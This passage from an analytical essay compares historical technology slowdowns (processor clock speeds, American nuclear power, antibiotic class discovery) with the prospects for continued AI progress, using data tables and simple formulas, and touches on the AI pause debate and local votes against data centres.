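When the voltage stops falling, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor and there are twice as many of them, so power doubles every generation. According to Hennessy, a chip about 1.5 centimetres on a side reaches the limit of air cooling at around 130 watts. In the last column, power rises by 40% a generation even though the clock speed stays fixed, so designers had to save energy just to keep power constant. They switched off idle parts of the chip and gave much of the extra area to memory, which switches less often. The table leaves out leakage, which could account for half of all power in fast chips by 2011.

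Chips had departed from Dennard's rule long before 2005. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the 1990s, and Danowitz and colleagues found that afterwards it fell only with roughly the square root of transistor size. As a result, power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the chips of 2005. This was not a problem at first, because the first 32-bit processors used only about 2 watts, but by 2005 there was no room left to increase power.

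Designers had also used up another source of speed. A processor handles instructions on an assembly line called a pipeline, and its clock can run faster if each stage does less. Pipelines grew from two stages in the 80386 to more than thirty in the last Pentium 4s. The shorter stages accounted for roughly half of the growth in clock speed, and without them the processors of 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz. Designers could not keep shortening the stages, because every stage has a fixed overhead and very short ones waste energy. After 2004 they went back to fewer, longer stages. Transistors kept getting faster during the plateau, but for some years those gains only offset the longer stages.

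### The turn to several cores

The rise in clock speeds ended within a few months. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, along with its server version. It postponed a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in the middle of the year and gave up on 4 GHz in the autumn. Intel's *Keynote Transcript* from that September describes processors with two or more cores as an "inflection point" for the industry. A core is a complete processor, and several can share a chip. Intel and its rival AMD began selling dual-core chips for personal computers in 2005.

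Under the power formula, two slower cores can do more work for each watt than one fast core. In a worked example from Hennessy, lowering both voltage and frequency by 15% cuts a processor's dynamic power to 61% of its original level. Two such cores can do up to 1.7 times the work of the original for about 1.2 times the power. A single core would need nearly five times the power to reach 1.7 times the work by raising voltage and frequency together.

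Chip makers could switch to multicore designs so quickly because the idea was old. In 1989 Intel's engineers predicted that the processor of 2000 would contain several general-purpose processors working in parallel. Yu noted in 1996 that this had not happened, because designers had found ways to carry out several instructions at once inside a single processor. IBM put two cores on a server chip in 2001. Multicore had been available for years, but raising clock speeds was the better option while it was still possible.

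Manufacturers stopped competing on clock speed because heat had made each further increase too expensive. Intel still wanted faster chips and had promised 10 GHz, but it failed to bring 4 GHz to market. Some commentators describe the plateau as a business decision, because higher clock speeds had become expensive and did little for most programs, which spent much of their time waiting for memory. They are partly right, since Intel had chips running above 4 GHz in its laboratories with extreme cooling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes further increases as questionable "from an economic perspective", which is weaker than calling them impossible.

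Programmers would have to redesign their software to benefit from new multicore chips, the software expert Herb Sutter argued in "The Free Lunch Is Over," an essay he posted in December 2004 and *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed in March 2005. The "free lunch" was that for decades, old programs had run faster on every new computer without anyone changing a line. A second core does nothing for a program with a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions that a core carries out in order, and the vast majority of applications had only one. Even a program with two threads would not run twice as fast on two cores, because the cores spend time coordinating and the threads wait for each other. Sutter also warned that many problems could not be split up at all.

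### How much speed a single thread lost

Hennessy and Patterson's chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019) gives growth rates for single-processor performance on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs.

| Period | Single-processor performance, growth per year | Clock speed, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% |
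| 2003–2011 | 23% | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | under 2% |

Clock speed plateaued abruptly, while performance growth slowed in stages over more than a decade. Compounding the annual rates gives at most a ninefold improvement in performance between 2003 and 2018, compared with more than five-hundredfold if the old rate of 52% a year had continued. It is fair to compare 2018 performance with either the 2003 level or the old trend, which explains why some people remember these years as stagnation and others don't.

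Most of the ninefold gain came from doing more work in each step. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) lists typical machines and their adjusted benchmark scores. A Pentium 4 at 3,200 MHz scored 8.1 in February 2004. A Core 2 Duo at only 1,867 MHz scored 11.4 in July 2006, and by June 2011 a cheap Pentium at 2,900 MHz scored 31.7, almost four times the 2004 result at a lower clock speed. In the eight years before 2004, however, scores had risen 28-fold. Danowitz and colleagues compared chips with the same clock speed and cache (the fast memory on the chip) and also found that single cores kept improving after 2005. *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) reports that clock speed has become a poor guide to performance among recent computers.

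The true gains were probably somewhat smaller than these scores imply. On one SPEC program, better compilers (the software that translates code into machine instructions) raised the score 18-fold on unchanged hardware. Many testers also turned on a feature that spreads a supposedly single-threaded program across several cores.

### What went on improving

Processors are the clearest case of progress continuing on a different measure. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors (Moore's law, the OECD's analogue for continued progress) but used them to add cores and other processing units. A 2001 Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and one core, while a 2010 Core i7 had 1.17 billion transistors and four cores. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and thousands of small arithmetic units, and it runs at about 2 GHz, well below the clock speed of a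 2003 Pentium.

The end of clock speed growth was still a large loss. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, breaks down a roughly millionfold performance gain over forty years. Clock speed rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, which contributed more than a factor of a thousand. Going from one core to 32 contributed a factor of 32, but only for work that can use all of them.

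The clock-speed plateau hurt graphics processors the least. Drawing a picture means doing the same calculation for many pixels, so their designers had always relied on many slow units working side by side. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided among many units just as well, and graphics processors later made deep learning practical. The rapid growth since 2010 in the computing power used to train leading AI models took place entirely during the plateau.

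The plateau may even have helped by making specialised chips worth designing. From 1994 to 2004, general-purpose processors gained 48% in performance per dollar each year, so a specialised chip with twice their performance per dollar lost its lead in less than two years. At the 8% annual rate of 2008 to 2013, the same lead lasts nine years. Thompson estimates how many chips a buyer must need before a specialised design pays off. When general-purpose progress slows from 48% to 8% a year, that number falls from 1,000,000 to 81,000 for a chip that is twice as fast, and from 83,000 to 15,000 for one that is a hundred times as fast.

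Hennessy attributes the greater speed of specialised chips to simpler control circuits, better use of memory and less precise arithmetic, with numbers of 8 to 16 bits instead of 32 or 64. Patterson predicted in 2018 that chips designed for machine learning would improve faster than the yearly doubling of transistor counts that Moore originally forecast in 1965.

It is less clear how much growth in performance per dollar slowed. Thompson's 8% is close to the official American price index, which shows quality-adjusted processor prices falling by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) rebuilt the index and found a fall of 42% a year. If they are right, growth in performance per dollar slowed much less than Thompson's figures imply, and the push towards specialised chips was also much weaker.

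### Whether a limit on a measure limits the goal

In the 2024 debate over AI scaling, one writer drew a general lesson from this history. People who bought computers wanted computing rather than transistor density or clock speed, so when one measure reached a physical limit, engineers improved others that were not near a limit. AI has the same gap between measures and goals. A benchmark has a maximum score, its questions leak into the training data, and some are faulty, so a flat score is weak evidence about ability. Developers want useful systems, which they can build by prompting models to reason step by step, generating synthetic training data, or combining many specialised parts in one model. A shortage of text or a disappointing return from larger models would therefore block one route to useful systems and leave others open. The writer accepts that some ultimate limit on AI may exist,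 but finds it suspiciously convenient to place that limit just below human ability.

Anyone who measured computing by clock speed would have concluded in 2005 that progress had ended, seven years before graphics processors set off the deep-learning boom. Forecasters who say that AI will stall because one input is running short have to show that no other input can replace it.

The weak point is the assumption that a replacement will be available and will serve the goal equally well. Software that could not run in parallel did lose. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the loss. If a share s of a program's work has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by

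1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

With 64 cores, a program that is 1% sequential runs 39 times as fast as on one core. A program that is 10% sequential runs 9 times as fast, and one that is 50% sequential runs less than twice as fast on any number of cores. The National Research Council pointed out that decades of software investment had assumed a single sequential processor. For the owners of that software, the 3.5% in the last row of the growth table was close to a real plateau, and progress in graphics processors did not help them.

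Airline passengers who wanted shorter flights lost out in the same way. The argument is also hard to test, because after any stall someone can find a measure that kept rising and call it the real goal. Forecasters can make it testable only by naming the goal beforehand. For AI, the goal might be the share of some kind of paid work that a system can do alone.

### The parallel with reasoning models

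AI developers made a comparable move in 2024. They shifted effort away from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, and focused more on training models to reason. They also let models use more computation on each answer.

This resembles the turn to multicore processors in several respects. Pretraining scale and clock speed were both means to better performance, and the alternatives were known before developers adopted them widely. Intel had foreseen chips with several cores in 1989, and researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In both cases, developers switched when the familiar method yielded less improvement for the resources it used. Diminishing returns from an AI method may therefore signal a switch to another method as well as a stall, so a forecaster should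 ask which alternatives already work on a small scale.

Extra cores help when a task can be split up, and extra attempts at an answer similarly help when something can check them. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For a computer-checked proof or a program with good tests, the checker can pick out a correct attempt, so the model achieves that 88% success rate. For a business plan, nobody can say which of the 20 attempts is the good one, so most of the benefit disappears. Training for reasoning also depends on checkable answers, which is why Hobbs and colleagues worry that its gains may not carry over from mathematics and code to other work. This limit may be less strict than Amdahl's law, which follows from arithmetic, because a model could learn habits from mathematics that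 help it elsewhere, and developers can train other models to act as judges.

The two slowdowns have different causes. Clock speed hit a physical barrier, and no amount of money would have brought a 10 GHz desktop chip to market in 2005. Pretraining has no equivalent of leakage current. Its returns shrink gradually as the cost rises, so developers can keep enlarging their models while also training them to reason, and the reasoning training benefits from a better pretrained model. "Change of measure" is too strong a term if it suggests that more pretraining can no longer improve models.

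The burden of the change also falls on different people. After 2004, programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit from new chips, and many never did. Someone who uses an AI model types the same request as before and gets a better answer, though it may take longer and cost more. AI users still get the "free lunch" that Sutter described, so this switch should spread faster than multicore software did.

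The history of clock speeds suggests that AI could advance through a series of approaches, each with its own limit, whereas the history of airliners suggests a single long halt. Multicore processors were only a partial success. Single-processor gains kept shrinking, most programs could use only a few cores, and the large advances came from graphics processors and then from chips built for machine learning. If AI follows the same course, training for reasoning will reach its own limits, and the tasks to watch are those whose results nobody can check automatically. If AI stopped improving at those tasks for a long time while its scores in mathematics and programming kept rising, they would be in the same position as sequential software after 2004.

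## Nuclear power after the 1970s

Unlike airliners and processors, nuclear power stalled in adoption. Reactors worked, and existing ones became steadily more productive, but American utilities stopped ordering new ones in the mid-1970s. This stall is the example people cite most often when they argue that rules or public opposition could halt AI.

A nuclear plant is cheap to fuel but very expensive to build. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) puts construction at 60 to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. A utility therefore commits most of the money years before it sells any power, and has to guess what demand will be when the plant opens.

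### Orders, cancellations and completions

The table uses government statistics from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. It counts a reactor as complete when it receives a full-power licence. Capacity is the maximum output, in gigawatts (GW), of all American reactors at the end of the period. One large reactor supplies about 1 GW.

| Period | Orders | Cancellations | Full-power licences | Capacity (GW) |
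|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 1966–70 | 88 | 0 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 9.0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 | 14.5 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 | 22.7 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 | 31.9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 37.3 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 43.8 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 46.3 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 50.8 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 49.7 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 51.8 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 56.0 |
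| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 | 60.0 |
| 1983–90 | 0 | 20 | 39 | 99.6 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 98.8 |

Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975. Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973 and 83 they had ordered earlier. Builders had already started work on nearly half of the cancelled reactors, according to POWER magazine (2018).

The United States kept opening nuclear reactors after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, although it is often said to have built none for decades. Regulators issued 51 of the country's 132 full-power licences after the accident, and capacity nearly doubled between 1978 and 1990. Utilities had ordered all of these plants by 1973. The last of them, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began (Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* gives the dates). No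 American reactor ordered between 1974 and the late 2000s ever ran. The first from the next round of orders, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024.

The date of the stall therefore depends on whether it is measured by orders or by capacity. Orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, but capacity kept rising until 1990. The country added 9.7 GW in 1985, more than in any other year.

Existing reactors also improved. In 1980 they produced 56% of what they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2002 the figure was 90%. Between 1990 and 2002 the output of American reactors rose by 35% with no increase in capacity.

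World nuclear capacity grew from roughly 135 GW in 1980 to 320 GW in 1990, then took 35 years to reach 400 GW. Nuclear output hit a record in 2025, according to the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. But total electricity supply grew faster, so nuclear power's share fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%.

### The forecasts for 2000

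In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published the official American forecast, *Nuclear power 1973-2000*. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) reports that the commission expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was 98 GW, so the forecast was eight to fifteen times too high. A NASA report, *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974), repeated an estimate that nuclear power would equal or exceed fossil power by 2000. In 2000, nuclear power supplied 20% of American electricity.

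In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 44 licensed reactors, 54 under construction and 109 on order. The forecasters could point to these reactors as support, but their combined capacity of 197.5 GW was less than a quarter of the low forecast, which therefore depended on decades of further orders.

Electricity demand could account for much of the error. It grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. At the old rate, demand in 2000 would have been 8.6 times its 1973 level, compared with 2.2 times at the new rate. A planner who extended the old trend would therefore have projected an electricity system four times too big, even with a correct forecast of nuclear power's share.

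### Which causes came first

Koomey and Hultman compare the popular explanations with the record in their essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (2011), which is the source of most of the dates in the table.

| Cause | When it took effect | Timing against the fall in orders (1974–75) |
|---|---|---|
| More safety rules | Federal guides on reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978 | Before and during |
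| Slower growth in demand | After the oil embargo of October 1973 | Just before |
| Longer construction | The shortest building times rose from about five years for plants begun in 1973 or later | Mostly after |
| High interest rates | Peak of about 20% around 1980 | After |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | Four years after |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Eleven years after |

Slower growth in electricity demand best fits the decline in reactor orders. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. This margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed at 30% or more through 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to order a reactor at any price. Slower demand growth also reduced the need for other large power plants, a change that reactor regulations can't explain.

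Safety rules also came early enough to matter. In 1971 a court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant forced regulators to review the environmental effects of every reactor. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the ruling affected 88 reactors that were already seeking permits, under construction or awaiting a licence. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that blamed regulation for a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. But utilities ordered more reactors in 1972 and 1973, after the ruling and as the rules multiplied, than in any other two years. They still expected demand to double every decade, so the rules alone did not deter them.

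Interest rates peaked too late to explain the fall in orders, although they had already reached 12% in 1974. High rates probably did more harm to projects already under construction, and utilities cancelled 48 reactors between 1979 and 1982.

Reactor orders collapsed four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused the collapse. By the end of 1978 utilities had also made 53 of the 124 cancellations in the table, or 43%. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the pre-accident share at 40% of all cancellations up to 2010. Utilities ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the accident, which contradicts the claim by Poberejsky and Gex (2024) that the country was on course for independence from imported energy, with a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, until the accident halted the growth of the fleet.

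The accident may still have made the stall longer. Pielke reports that reactors under construction at the time, and finished later, had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Some of the increase continued an older trend, but new safety requirements clearly added to it. Nobody can know whether utilities would have returned to reactors in the late 1980s without the accident, but Koomey and Hultman doubt it, partly because a 1978 law had opened electricity generation to independent companies. Their investors would have had to pay for cost overruns, which utilities had usually passed on to customers.

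By the time of the Chernobyl accident, American utilities had ordered no new reactors for eight years. The accident mattered more in Europe, where Italy, for example, closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum.

### How costs can rise with experience

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. Analysts often describe this with a power law,

C = a × x^(−b),

where C is the cost of a unit, x is the total built so far, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the "learning rate" is the percentage saved, 100 × (1 − 2^(−b)). Forecasts for new reactors usually assume a rate between 1% and 10%.

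*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) fitted this curve to 107 American plants and found a learning rate of −115%. Costs rose 2.15-fold with each doubling of the capacity built so far, or about tenfold over three doublings. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs with more than 8 GW installed, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

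Rules, wages and reactor sizes all changed while capacity was growing, and the curve includes their effects as well as those of experience, so it doesn't show that practice made builders worse at their jobs. But experience did raise costs in several indirect ways.

As reactors ran, engineers discovered new ways they could fail. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, for instance, led to stricter rules. Regulators often applied such rules to plants already under construction. Changing a drawing to let a pipe pass through a beam costs almost nothing. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to reroute the pipe while other crews wait. In a 1980 study, workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work.

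Feedback was also slow. Utilities ordered large reactors before they had much experience running smaller ones, and some builders started construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. Gielecki and Hewlett give estimated and final costs for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, excluding interest.

| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
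|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities kept raising their initial cost estimates for nuclear plants, but the estimates were always too low. Their estimate for plants begun in 1976–77 was below the final cost of plants begun eight years earlier, many of which were just opening.

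Delay then added interest. The figures above are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it could be built in a night. If a utility spends the money evenly over T years and pays interest at rate r, it owes

overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

on the day the plant opens. Five years at 5% adds 14% to the cost, and twelve years at 10% adds 93%.

Regulation's share of the cost increase is hard to establish. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase. Pielke attributes this largely to changing rules, and a government database from the time lists changing rules, inadequate planning and low morale among the causes.

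Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety checks that interrupted work on site, 30% to research and design changes, and most of the rest to builders' worsening performance. The Institute for Progress applies the safety-check figure to whole plants in 1976–88, which is a large extrapolation because the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's total. Dividing the increase among these causes also requires judgement, since safety rules influenced the design changes and probably workers' morale.

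Past reactor costs were a good guide to later projects. Koomey and Hultman's *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007) calculated the full cost of electricity leaving 99 American reactors, including construction, fuel and operation. Some forecasts for new reactors were far below the historical medians, and the paper argued that these needed special justification. The two new Vogtle reactors, first estimated at $14 billion, cost about $35 billion.

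### The countries that kept building

France built 58 reactors to three successive designs, all for one state-owned utility. The 34 reactors of the first series usually took 65 to 90 months to build, when American plants often took more than 150. France stopped ordering in the early 1990s largely because it had enough reactors, which by then supplied about three quarters of its electricity.

Costs rose in France as well, though much less than in the United States. In a 2010 study of the French programme, Arnulf Grubler blamed the technology itself, because each generation of reactors was larger and more complex and needed more backup systems and more material per kilowatt. Pielke replies that costs rose only modestly within each series and jumped when the utility chose to change designs.

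Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) made the broadest comparison in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built, and concluded that nuclear technology has no "inherent cost escalation trend". Pielke's cost figures for four of those countries come from this paper. Their best example of falling costs is South Korea, which built one standard design repeatedly. In 2010 dollars, its costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, then rose slightly.

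Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), objected strongly.

- Overnight costs leave out interest, a large part of what a slow project really costs.
- The South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them.
- The French data left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. The total was €73 billion in the data, €83 billion with these costs and €106 billion with interest.
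- Costs did fall in the early American programme, but small demonstration plants say little about large modern reactors.
- Almost every country in the sample showed rising costs from the 1970s onwards.

The critics also complained that the data were not public, but the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers them for download in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had confused learning curves with experience curves. A learning curve isolates the effect of practice, whereas an experience curve also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

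The critics are right that falling costs are rare and that the South Korean numbers need an audit. But they agree that costs depend on each country's institutions, which is enough to show that the American increase was not inevitable. Adding interest would also widen the gap between the United States and South Korea, because South Korea built its plants much faster.

China is now a second example of falling costs. Pielke cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which costs fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the latest design, as Chinese parts replaced imports that were about twice the price. China had 64 working reactors and 37 under construction in September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). The stall was therefore regional, starting in the United States and spreading through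 much of Europe but not to China.

### The restart as of late 2026

Owners are working to restart three closed American reactors, partly to supply data centres. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for Duane Arnold in Iowa. Regulators also allowed Palisades in Michigan to return to operating status that year. The three reactors total just over 2 GW, about 2% of American nuclear capacity, and few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart.

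Thirty-eight countries have endorsed the goal of tripling world nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. The World Nuclear Association calculates that national targets and known projects would bring the total to 1,457 GW, but no project has been identified for 559 GW of that. Construction starts would have to reach about six times their current rate by the mid-2030s.

Actual construction is concentrated in China and Russia. The association counts nine starts in China and two in Russia in 2025, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts one fewer in Russia. Chinese and Russian designs account for 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade. World capacity did not grow in 2025, because 3 GW opened and 3 GW closed. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (Ihédate, 2026) found construction under way in 11 countries, five fewer than two years earlier.

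About 196 GW of nuclear capacity is under construction or planned worldwide, but much of it might never open. In March 1974 the United States alone had 171 GW under construction or on order, and more than half of that never opened.

A long stall also makes a restart harder. At Vogtle, between 40 and 80% of some components failed their tests, and the workforce had little experience building reactors after a gap of about thirty years. A similar project in South Carolina collapsed in 2017 after its owners spent $9 billion. But Vogtle's second new reactor cost less than its first, so builders can relearn how to build reactors if they get enough orders.

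### Regulation as a way to stop a technology

One argument in the debate over pausing AI uses American nuclear power as a precedent. After 1978, no newly ordered reactor opened in the United States until 2023, because regulators made new plants uneconomical. The rest of society carried on, without the nuclear war, economic collapse or police state that someone in 1978 might have expected such a halt to involve. According to the argument, rules could stop AI in the same undramatic way. Its other examples of technologies that societies have held back are human genetic modification and geoengineering. Another part of the argument is that innovation depends on a few places with the right people and money, so if regulation crushes one of them, the work doesn't simply move elsewhere.

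The economy kept growing, which counts against the idea that halting a major technology must end in disaster. But the precedent is weaker evidence about regulation. Orders collapsed when utilities no longer needed the power, and coal, gas and greater efficiency could replace reactors, so Americans barely noticed the missing plants. A ban on AI would be harder to sustain if AI could do valuable work that nothing else could do as cheaply.

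Critics also point out that researchers can work on AI from almost anywhere, that anyone can copy a finished model as a file, and that whoever adopts powerful AI may gain a large economic advantage. As algorithms improve, ordinary computers might be enough to build powerful AI, and some critics fear that only a worldwide police state could then enforce a ban. Supporters of the precedent reply that laws can still apply to researchers and companies that move, that training leading models takes large numbers of chips from very few suppliers, and that algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent had left. They accept that most of their historical cases cover about fifty years, so they are weak evidence about much longer pauses.

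The nuclear industry shifted slowly from the United States to other countries. Before 1980, American companies supplied 80% of the world's reactors, and today China and Russia dominate new construction. If AI development shifted as slowly, a national ban could delay it for decades. But AI development could shift much faster, because rival states already have laboratories close to the frontier, while China didn't begin building its first large commercial reactor until 1987.

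### Data centres and local opposition

American voters have started to restrict the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, local ballots in 10 states included 41 measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

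Gielecki and Hewlett noted in 1994 that polls sometimes showed support for nuclear power in general, but that few people would accept a new plant nearby. Many people who use AI every day may likewise object to a data centre near them.

But local votes are much weaker than the federal safety requirements that reactor builders faced, which applied at every site in the country. A company that can't build a data centre in one town can try another town, state or country, especially if the centre is for training models and doesn't need to be near users. Local bans would limit total capacity only if they covered most places with enough electricity. A state or federal ban would be a closer parallel to the reactor rules.

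Data centres also take less time to build than reactors, often a year or two, so the rules have less time to change during construction. The November measures mostly concern new projects. Rules that forced companies to rebuild half-finished sites, or to find their own electricity after construction had begun, would more closely resemble the rule changes that made reactors so expensive.

Existing sites can also increase their output. American reactors produced 35% more electricity in 2002 than in 1990, with no net increase in capacity. Data-centre owners can make larger gains by replacing old chips with faster ones, as long as they have enough power and cooling. A halt to data-centre construction would therefore slow the growth of computing power but not stop it immediately.

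The more worrying parallel is with demand. Like the utilities of 1973, data-centre developers are spending heavily on the assumption that rapid growth will continue. If customers buy less AI than they expect, companies will cancel projects, and people may blame local opposition, much as they blamed Three Mile Island for a collapse that had started years earlier. A forecaster could tell the two causes apart by checking whether cancellations were more common in places with new restrictions. A fall in new contracts and permits would give an earlier warning than a fall in completed buildings, because data centres could keep opening for a year or two after developers had stopped planning more.

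## Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s

The OECD chose antibiotics for its Progress Slows scenario because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, discoveries slowed once researchers had picked the "low-hanging fruit" that existing methods could reach. This description fits the discovery of new antibiotic classes better than the development of new drugs. A class is a family of drugs that share a core structure and usually attack bacteria in the same way. The discovery of new classes nearly stopped, but chemists kept making new members of old classes long after the 1960s, and Perros (2015), in *A sustainable model for antibiotics*, puts the peak in approvals of new antibiotics in the 1980s.

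New classes matter because bacteria evolve resistance. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) lists 14 classes, and researchers had seen resistance to every one within seven years of the first drug's introduction. A modified version of an existing drug can work for a while, but bacteria that resist one member of a class often resist others. A slowdown in discovery therefore does more harm here than in most technologies, because existing drugs keep losing effectiveness, whereas AI models don't degrade in this way.

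### Screening the soil

The boom came from a single method. Selman Waksman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, had noticed that some soil bacteria stop others from growing, and in 1939 he began to test them systematically. Researchers grew colonies of soil bacteria on a plate, covered them with a layer of jelly containing a test microbe, and looked for clear spots where the microbe had not grown. A clear spot meant the colony underneath was making an antibiotic. Alexander Fleming had found penicillin in a similar way in 1928, but by accident.

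Waksman's laboratory screened well over 10,000 strains, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*, a 2019 review. In 1943 the laboratory found streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. Drug companies copied the method and asked employees to bring home soil from their travels.

The table counts Lewis's 14 classes by decade.

| Decade | Classes discovered | Classes introduced |
|---|---|---|
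| 1920s | 1 | 0 |
| 1930s | 1 | 2 |
| 1940s | 5 | 2 |
| 1950s | 3 | 4 |
| 1960s | 2 | 1 |
| 1970s | 0 | 0 |
| 1980s | 1 | 0 |
| 1990s | 1 | 1 |
| 2000s | 0 | 2 |
| 2010–12 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the drugs behind the apparent revival after 1990 in the right-hand column were old discoveries. The five classes introduced between 1998 and 2012 were introduced an average of 35 years after their discovery, compared with less than five years for the nine earlier ones. Fidaxomicin, introduced in 2011, was discovered in 1948. Companies had passed over several of these compounds as unattractive and returned to them only when they had nothing better.

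Lewis names daptomycin, found in 1986, as the last useful antibiotic from a new class, while Silver (2022), in *Recent advances and challenges in antibacterial drug development*, dates the last such discovery to 1984. Both leave out bedaquiline, discovered in 1997, which works only against the tuberculosis bacterium and its relatives. By the early 2020s, almost forty years had passed since the last such discovery, or about twenty-five counting bedaquiline. For classes that work against a broad range of bacteria, the gap was about sixty years.

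### Why the same compounds kept turning up

Some antibiotics are far more common in soil bacteria than others. Lewis reports estimates of how common they are, based on work by the microbiologist Richard Baltz.

| Antibiotic | Share of strains that make it | Strains screened per find |
|---|---|---|
| Streptothricin | 10% | 10 |
| Streptomycin | 1% | 100 |
| Tetracycline | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Erythromycin | 0.0005% | 200,000 |
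| Daptomycin | 0.00002% | 5 million |

If a share p of strains makes a compound, the chance of finding it at least once among n strains is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 63% when n = 1/p. A laboratory that screened five million strains to find daptomycin could expect to meet streptomycin 50,000 times and streptothricin 500,000 times along the way. A clear spot on a plate looks much the same whichever compound caused it, so researchers had to do further work on each one to find out whether it was new. Baltz estimated that the next useful class would take about ten million strains.

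This pattern produces a slowdown without a ceiling. Suppose that every tenfold increase in screening brings the same number of new classes, a. The total after n strains is then

N = a × log₁₀ n.

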